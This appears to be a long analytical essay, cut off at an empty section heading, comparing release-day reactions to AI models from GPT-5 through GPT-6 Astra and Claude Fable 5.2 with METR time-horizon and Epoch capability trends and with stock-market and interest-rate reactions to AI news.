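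In the same article, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said that people had expected "something totally new" and had not got it. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had tested GPT-5 and found it mid-tier across a range of tasks, though fast and good value. He thought AI companies were coming to accept that they were building infrastructure for products. Michael Hiltzik, a business columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, was the most pessimistic. He wrote that the perception of AI as relentlessly overtaking human intelligence had ended the day GPT-5 was released, and told readers to get ready for a crash.

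| Claim in August 2025 | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 brought nothing totally new (Wolf) | Right about GPT-5 |
| AI companies are turning to products (Kapoor) | Partly right. They sold far more products, especially for coding, and kept building much stronger models |
| AI may be hitting a wall (*Financial Times*) | Wrong. Coding agents became dependable that November, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis in the autumn of 2026 |
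| The scaling approach to AGI has failed (Marcus) | GPT-5 was a poor test of it, and whether it will lead to AGI is undecided |
| Faith in AI's progress is over and a crash is coming (Hiltzik) | Wrong about the faith. No crash has come, though one still could |

GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had probably not scaled it up much. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each reportedly used about ten times as much effective computing power as the model before. Wildeford estimated that the hardware for another tenfold increase would not be ready until the end of 2025. He lists four ways to improve a model: training a bigger one on more data, which is the oldest method, training it by trial and error on problems with known answers, giving it more computing time for each answer, and providing tools such as web search. Since progress after 2025 drew on all four, Marcus can still maintain that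 size alone would not have been enough. But many readers took him to mean that progress was ending, when in fact it continued.

The *Financial Times* article also made the mood among experts look gloomier than it was. The original version quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage as saying that people would naturally focus on applications more than on abstract ideas like AGI, but left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper later restored that sentence. Altman was quoted as saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better", but he also said that the models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

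Even Wildeford, who was right about GPT-5 itself, may have concluded too much from it. He thought its modest gains were strong evidence against the idea that trial-and-error training could produce very fast progress. Willison said in a May 2026 talk that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using this kind of training to improve the code their models wrote. The results became apparent three months after Wildeford's review.

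### Coding agents, November 2025

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read a project's files, change them, run the code and try again. Anthropic had offered Claude Code since February 2025, and OpenAI had a coding agent called Codex. In November 2025 both companies released better models for these agents, GPT-5.1 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. Over the next few months many programmers came to see that November as a turning point in their work.

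When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 on November 24, it reported testers as saying that tasks "near-impossible" for its previous model a few weeks earlier were now within reach. Most releases come with similar statements. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), a retrospective from the first anniversary, says this one "held up" and calls Opus 4.5 a consequential model "with hindsight".

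On January 4, 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, Willison (2026) wrote that the new models felt like an inflection point, where a small improvement had suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. In his talk in May he said it had taken "a little while" for this to become clear. The software author Martin Fowler had reached the same view by May 1. His *November Inflection* (2026) quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and "wasn't aware of it at the time". Tornhill's remark is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, because nobody can know which handwritten lines are their last until they have stopped writing code by hand.

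Several things delayed recognition. The title of best model changed hands five times in a month, so each release was news for only a few days. Programmers also needed time to try the agents on real work, and Fowler thinks many found that time only during the Christmas holiday. Above all, the gains looked small. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) calls the November models incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line", from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

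Simple arithmetic shows how a small gain can have this effect. Suppose a coding job takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it finishes the job with probability

*p*⁵⁰.

If an agent has a 0.98 probability of getting each step right, it finishes 36% of 50-step jobs, and a programmer may spend more time repairing failures than the successes save. At 0.995 it finishes 78%, more than twice as many, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of only 1.5 percentage points. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, reviewers should probably pay more attention to whether a model can complete whole jobs than to how much better its individual answers look.

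Willison had time to experiment, but he admits that he still got over-excited that December and started wildly ambitious projects, including a slow and insecure version of the JavaScript language that nobody needed. He later abandoned many of these projects. His January post also placed GPT-5.2 in November, although OpenAI released it in December, and Fowler repeated the error. These mistakes are small, but they show that even close observers can quickly lose track of which model did what.

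Most of this evidence is testimony from enthusiastic programmers, and Fowler quotes Willison, so their opinions are not independent. It shows that the way they work changed, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the supply of useful software grew. Within those limits, the release-day press treated the November models as one more round in a race and largely missed what programmers later valued most. Willison remains cautious about new releases. On November 24, 2026, he had been using Claude Fable 5.2 since its release about two weeks before and was getting an extraordinary amount done, but he still could not decide whether it was a new inflection point or "just another incremental improvement".

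### The mathematicians' warning, June 2026

On June 2, 2026, academics published a declaration on AI and mathematics. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that more than 150 professors backed it and that it warned governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities. Futurism called it perhaps the strongest public rebuke so far and thought it cast doubt on claims of a revolution in the field. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 weeks later.

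The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which 16 people wrote and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns policymakers under the heading "Don't believe the hype" that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, before they rely on press releases. It does not claim that AI cannot do important mathematics, which would have been one of the most quickly and clearly refuted judgments on record.

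The declaration's opening acknowledges that AI may already have begun "a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. It tells professional societies to prepare for someone to announce major results "using unconventional means", which is close to what happened that autumn. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* notes that the document does not oppose AI in mathematics. The declaration's main complaints are that companies train models on mathematicians' work without consent, give too little credit to earlier researchers, and announce results before anyone can review them. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, explains that both optimists and pessimists about AI worried that publicity would distort the purpose of mathematics.

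The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof bore out the declaration's complaint about attribution. The declaration's technical warning, that AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, has held up less well. It extended this warning to formal proofs, because somebody has to translate between the computer's definitions and the human ones. That difficulty is real but limited, because people only have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, and Lean checks the rest. The computer-checked proofs of the following months were correct.

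The declaration also objected to companies using mathematical feats as a measure of their products' general reasoning. The proofs show that the models became extremely good at problems whose answers a computer can check, but they don't show whether that skill carries over to other work.

A minister who read only the headline would have been badly prepared for September. The declaration described AI "as of May 2026" and made no forecast, but readers naturally take a warning against hype as a prediction that AI will achieve less than the companies claim. In mathematics, the companies' claims were, if anything, too modest. The declaration could have prevented the misreading with one sentence saying that its authors expected the models to keep improving.

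Later criticism more clearly accepted that AI was capable. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a statement against what they called a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and their own. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that they objected to the "mass production" of proofs and argued that mathematics should advance human understanding. Their complaint assumes that AI can produce proofs in quantity. One signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before, but he became more critical of AI companies as their models became more capable. By September he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" and thought that companies were racing to build powerful systems regardless of their value to society.

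### "AGI has arrived", September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on social media that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

Huang has an obvious interest in the claim, though this doesn't make it false. More seriously, he had already declared that AGI had arrived earlier that year. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of AI agents on that occasion. If AGI had arrived by then, GPT-6 Astra could not be its arrival, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term.

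OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on September 6 for the industry to slow its research and releases voluntarily because people were not ready for the effects, according to *AI發展是否走到轉捩點？* ("Has AI development reached a turning point?") (葉, 2026). He and Huang agreed that something momentous was happening but disagreed about what to do, much as Fermi and Szilard did over fission. Their agreement is not strong evidence, since both worked for companies that gain when the public thinks AI is powerful, although the slowdown Pachocki wanted would have reduced his own company's sales.

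Nobody can yet classify Huang's verdict as a hit or a false alarm, because three months is too short to judge the consequences of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has already released a successor. More time will not settle whether the term "AGI" applies unless people agree on what it means. The Taiwanese report defines it as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while many companies use looser definitions that cover only most economically valuable work. Huang could have made his claim checkable by naming jobs that GPT-6 Astra would be able to do without supervision and a date by which employers would be using it for them.

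## Release-day reactions against measured capability trends

Researchers can measure how far GPT-6 Astra and other new models exceed earlier ones, whether or not Astra deserves to be called AGI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon". Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Readers can check release-week reviews against both measures.

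### How the two measures work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* grows:

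*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

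Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, because each covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model of capability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* will get

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

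where *α* reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. They used a computer to find the values that best fitted 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test. The published index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes.

Neither calculation uses release dates. But when researchers plot the results by date, time horizons grow by a roughly constant multiple each year, and the best index scores rise by a roughly constant number of points. An observer can then replace "Is this a breakthrough?" with "Is this release above the trend line?" If horizons double every *d* months, and the trend predicted a horizon of *H*₀ but the new model reaches *H*, the model is

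*d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

months ahead. With a four-month doubling time, a model with twice the predicted horizon is four months early, and one that is a year early needs eight times the predicted horizon. AI Impacts measures jumps in other technologies in much the same way.

### Small steps on a steep trend

If a measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. But if developers release a new model every month, each model scores about 19% higher than the last. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor will therefore write lukewarm reviews all year, despite the large total gain.

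METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Gain from one monthly release to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 10% |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 19% |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 21% |

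Yearly progress became about three times as fast, but the monthly gain rose only from 10% to 21%. More frequent releases can make even that increase hard to notice. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that GPT-4 seemed astonishing partly because people compared it with much older technology. When GPT-5 appeared, they compared it with competitors' models from the previous few months.

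### GPT-5 against the trend

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. The result fell modestly short of the roughly 2 hours 45 minutes that forecasters had collectively expected.

Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and considers both gains consistent with the long-term trend. Allowing for the time between releases, growth was no slower from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

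| Comparison | Gain in time horizon | Months between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 34 | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 29 | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5-fold | 3.7 | 6.5 months |

Reviewers who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and those who compared it with o3 were therefore seeing about the same rate of progress. Epoch's index gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and GPT-5 scored 0.14 units higher than o3. At that rate, the gain is about three months of progress, and GPT-5 came out a little under four months after o3.

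Forecasters expected more because time horizons had been growing faster in 2024 and early 2025 than before. Starting from o3, a seven-month doubling time predicts 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR found, while a four-month doubling time predicts nearly three hours. GPT-5's measured horizon was therefore on the long-run trend and below the recent one. But METR's margin of error ran from one hour to four and a half hours, so the measurement could not show which trend GPT-5 was following, and the half-hour shortfall was too small to justify disappointment.

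Some of the evidence that progress had slowed came from benchmarks with little room left for improvement. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter named two, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it and GPT-4 scored 86%, so GPT-5 could gain at most 14 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

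### Above the line or on a steeper one

Forecasters who follow the measured trend can also go wrong. On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous record. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the January forecast was much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is above the January forecast but closer to it than to the March one. METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then, so the comparison is approximate. Still, Cotra knew the data as well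 as anyone and seems to have overreacted to one impressive release.

Early reactions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 suggested a larger advance than its score on Epoch's capabilities index did. In June, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the model a step change comparable to the Claude models of the previous November, according to the newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called it the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 scored 161 on the index, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The record had been rising about 14 points a year, and at that rate a one-point gain takes less than a month.

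Both assessments may be right. The index compared Fable 5 with the best model from any company, while Cherny compared it with earlier Claude models, which had not held the record for more than a year. Independent scores were also less clear because the model's safeguards blocked some test questions. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to an older model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

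A later experiment supports the reviewers' judgments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot used a single task of a kind that suits current models, but it measured something closer to what Karpathy and Cherny described.

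Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had the opposite reception. Epoch reported two days later that it had scored a record 174 and beaten the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months before Fable 5.2. At the trend's rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen by two to three points in that time. Yet Willison was still undecided about Fable 5.2 two weeks after its release, by which time GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied its score.

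Whether Fable 5.2 was above trend depends on which trend it is compared with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding of METR's November assessment of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic: since October 2025, progress had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier had sped up twofold, the trend would be 28 points a year and Fable 5.2's five-point gain would be exactly on it.

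In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models, using different trend lines and leaving out different models. The reader thought there had been a substantial jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, then a moderate acceleration. With so few models, a jump is hard to distinguish from a faster pace until several more appear. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting AI because a single jump adds a few months of progress once, while a faster pace keeps adding more.

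### How much a single measurement can show

The newest and most capable models are the hardest to measure because few of METR's tasks are difficult enough for them. METR's early 2026 suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

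METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the 12-hour figure depends on the choice of tasks and on results on the easy ones. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts it to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Counterintuitively, the estimate would have fallen to nine hours if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses the 50% mark at a shorter task length.

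METR's time horizon trend is much more certain than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for doubts about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals nearly five months of progress, which is longer than the gap between most major releases. METR's data can therefore show that AI is improving quickly without showing whether a new model is unusual.

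METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it did not publish a time horizon for Opus 4.5 until December 19, 2025, more than three weeks after the release. Harder tests are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

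Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not be equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, so GPT-5's 25-fold gain over it covered most of the two-to-30-minute range. Comparing that gain with GPT-4's 36-fold gain, most of which came on shorter tasks, probably overstates GPT-5's improvement.

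*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes this objection further, arguing that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. A degree Celsius, by contrast, always stands for the same difference in temperature. If Lewis is right, benchmarks can rank models but cannot show whether one was a large or small improvement over another. That would undermine the idea of a trend line for capability, though people could still use one to predict the next score.

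Both measures also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where automatic marking makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

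Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He used models' index scores to estimate their time horizons, defined as the length of task they complete 80% of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained, so a new employee could start on them at once, whereas real work depends on knowledge of earlier decisions and existing code. A constant ratio between the figures would not matter much to a forecaster, because both would grow at the same rate. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

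### From capability to effect

Even with a perfect measure of capability, we would not know a model's consequences. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that they took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools were making them faster. When METR gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. Those models are long out of date, and the 2026 pilot suggests that newer ones save a lot of time. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust testimonials in release week.

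Large gains in coding have not produced equally large gains in finished software. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. Unless those steps also speed up, a model that writes code twice as fast will produce much less than twice as much useful software.

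Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people's habits and organisations change, as it did when factories adopted electric power. On this view, a model can be far above the trend line and still change little for years. The coding study supports this view, but it covers only one industry over a short period. Companies may yet reorganise around the new tools.

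Their argument is weakest where an organisation can use a new model without waiting for anyone else to change. AI laboratories are the clearest case, since they can use a model in their own research before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is correct, a model's most important early effect may be on the development of the next model, which neither sales figures nor release-week reviews would show.

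## What share prices and bond yields made of AI releases

Investors try to predict how an AI release will affect profits, which benchmark scores do not measure. Their reactions can be dated and measured in dollars, but prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers first have to work out how much of a price movement the release caused.

### How an event study works

The usual method is the event study. The researcher estimates a share's expected return, meaning the return it would have earned if the event had not happened. A common way is to use the share's earlier returns to find how strongly it moves with the whole market. The abnormal return is the rest of the movement:

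abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ).

Here *R* is the share's actual return and *R*ₘ is the market's, while *α* and *β* come from the earlier returns. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.5, and the share rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 2%.

Only surprises move a price, because investors who expect good news have already bought the shares. Suppose an event is worth *V* to a company and investors think it has a probability *π* of happening. When it happens, the company's value rises by only

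(1 − *π*)*V*.

If investors are already 90% sure that a release worth $100 billion to its developer will succeed, its success adds only $10 billion to the developer's market value. A small reaction can therefore mean that a release is unimportant or that investors expected it. The market's small reaction to the long-awaited GPT-5 fits either explanation.

### Share prices and patents

The largest test of whether such market reactions contain information used patents. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) studied 1.8 million patents granted to listed American companies between 1926 and 2010. The patent office announces grants on Tuesdays, so the researchers took each company's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the market's. For example, shares in the biotechnology firm Genex beat the market by 67% after it received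 a patent on engineered proteins in 1990, and 775 later patents cited that patent.

Most reactions are much smaller. Kogan and colleagues estimated that news of the patent accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in these three-day returns, so they used a formula that treats most of each movement as noise. The returns ranged from about −10% to +11%, excluding the highest and lowest 1%, but the portion the formula attributed to patents ranged only from 0.1% to 1.1%.

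Patents with higher estimated values later collected more citations. The link disappeared when the researchers replaced the real grant dates with random ones, a test they repeated 500 times. Among patents in the same technology and year, those with twice as many citations had estimated values about 13% higher, partly because the formula multiplies the return by the company's size. Among patents that the same company received in the same year, the gap was only about 0.3%, so investors' reactions were little help in picking out a company's most cited patents.

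Investors are not trying to predict citations, though. In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system for reserving an aeroplane's lavatory. It ranked in the top fifth of that year's patents by citations, but IBM's shares fell slightly, and the company later stopped paying to keep the patent. Investors' reactions also predicted growth to some extent. Companies whose new patents were unusually valuable, judged by those reactions, grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over the next five years, and their competitors grew less.

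Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for breakthroughs in the text of nine million patents instead. They gave each patent the score

*q* = similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five,

and called the top tenth breakthroughs. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent illustrates the idea, since it was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later patents used constantly. About 250 famous patents had an average rank at the 74th percentile, compared with the 54th when ranked by citations. The score still put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

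Nobody can calculate this score on the day a patent is granted, because it requires ten years of later patents, but it can be used afterward to check what investors thought that day. Kelly and colleagues compared patents that the same company received in the same field and year. A patent at the 90th percentile of the score had an estimated market value only 0.23% to 0.47% higher than the median patent. Investors seem to have barely distinguished future breakthroughs from a company's ordinary patents.

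The formula may understate investors' skill. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula undervalues the most valuable patents and overvalues the least valuable. Because it treats most of every large price rise as noise, it does the same to the rare rise that was deserved. Raw returns avoid this fault but are so noisy that they reveal little about any single patent. The same problem arises with an AI release, which happens only once.

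### From ChatGPT to the software sell-off

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examined share prices after the release of ChatGPT. It measured each company's exposure to generative AI from the mix of occupations in its workforce (UCLA Anderson Review, *They’re Calling It the AI Bull Market*). A portfolio that bought the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth would have earned about 5% in the two weeks after the release, or 0.44% a day. The gap between the two groups widened when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024).

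If ChatGPT caused the gap, investors saw its importance within two weeks, although OpenAI's own staff had expected little of it. But one event is weak evidence, and other news may have helped some of the same companies. On the day of the release, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and American shares jumped about 3%. The researchers also devised their measure of exposure after the event, so the portfolio shows which companies gained but not whether an investor could have planned to buy them.

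Studying many releases reduces the problem of coincidence. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 by other developers. Over the three days around a release by one of the five named companies, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by an average of about 1.1%, after adjusting for the market. For the other developers' releases, the gap was about 0.3%. Investors apparently paid more attention to the leading laboratories, but these averages cannot show whether investors reacted most to the releases that later mattered most.

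In 2026, some of the most dramatic reactions were falls in the shares of companies that AI might replace. In early February, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its Claude Cowork tool to particular industries. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors panicked, fearing that such tools would make traditional business software obsolete. Financial companies' shares fell on February 5, when Anthropic released a Claude model that could analyse company accounts, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). US software shares fell again in April, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026).

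The February sell-off began with the plug-ins, days before the release of Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at more than twice the previous record. Investors were judging a threat to particular products, which can be large even when the capability jump is small. They did not sell everything, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which examined events between January and March, found that reactions differed with companies' business models. Whether the fears were justified depends on software companies' profits over several years.

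### Nvidia on January 27, 2025

The best-known market reaction to an AI release came on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut the company's value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Subtracting the index's fall from Nvidia's gives an abnormal return of about −15.5%. This understates the reaction, because Nvidia made up nearly 7% of the index and its fall caused most of the index's decline.

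A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, with distant profits counting for less. A 17% fall in Nvidia's share price therefore meant investors had cut their estimate of its future profits by about a sixth, or wanted a higher return for the risk of holding the shares. They reasoned that if DeepSeek could build a good model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips.

That follows only if people do not use much more AI when it gets cheaper. If each task needs a tenth as many chips as before and people run ten times as many tasks, demand for chips stays the same. If they run 8.3 times as many, demand falls by 17%, and if they run 20 times as many, it doubles. The fall in Nvidia's shares could therefore reflect a fairly small change in investors' views of how much AI people would use. Shares in some companies that buy AI rose that day, including the software company Salesforce,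 which gained about 4%.

The timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that prices absorb public information at once. DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December. In the first four trading days after R1's release, Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 4%, helped by news of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. An event study with a three-day window would have recorded R1 as good news for Nvidia. Investors may have needed a week to understand the model, or they may have reacted to its sudden fame and to each other.

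Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost tripled in under two years, from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash to $57 billion in the quarter reported in November 2025 and $115.8 billion in the quarter reported a year later. The last figure comes from *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, by the news agency Xinhua (November 2026).

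A share price is an average over possible futures, so the sellers were not necessarily wrong. Suppose investors saw only two futures, a boom in which Nvidia was worth $4 trillion and a slump in which it was worth $1 trillion. The company's value before the fall, about $3.5 trillion, would imply an 83% chance of a boom. Its value afterwards, $2.9 trillion, would imply 63%. A boom followed, but both prices implied that it was more likely than not, so the outcome counts only slightly in favour of the earlier price and cannot refute the later one.

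Revenue also depended on developments nobody could be sure of in January 2025, such as the spread of coding agents, which use a lot of computing power. Showing that investors overreact to AI news would require many such falls and evidence that the shares usually recover faster than the market. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day but did not close above their earlier price until June.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

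Share prices are an awkward guide to transformative AI, because a technology that made everyone richer might still bankrupt the companies that now sell it. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They argued that these should be high if people expect advanced AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly.

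People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who think they may be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. A simple version of the standard theory is

*r* = *ρ* + *p* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% a year adds nine percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution and so lowers rates.

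In 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the life of those loans or markets were badly underestimating it, but the rates alone could not show which.

### Bond yields around releases

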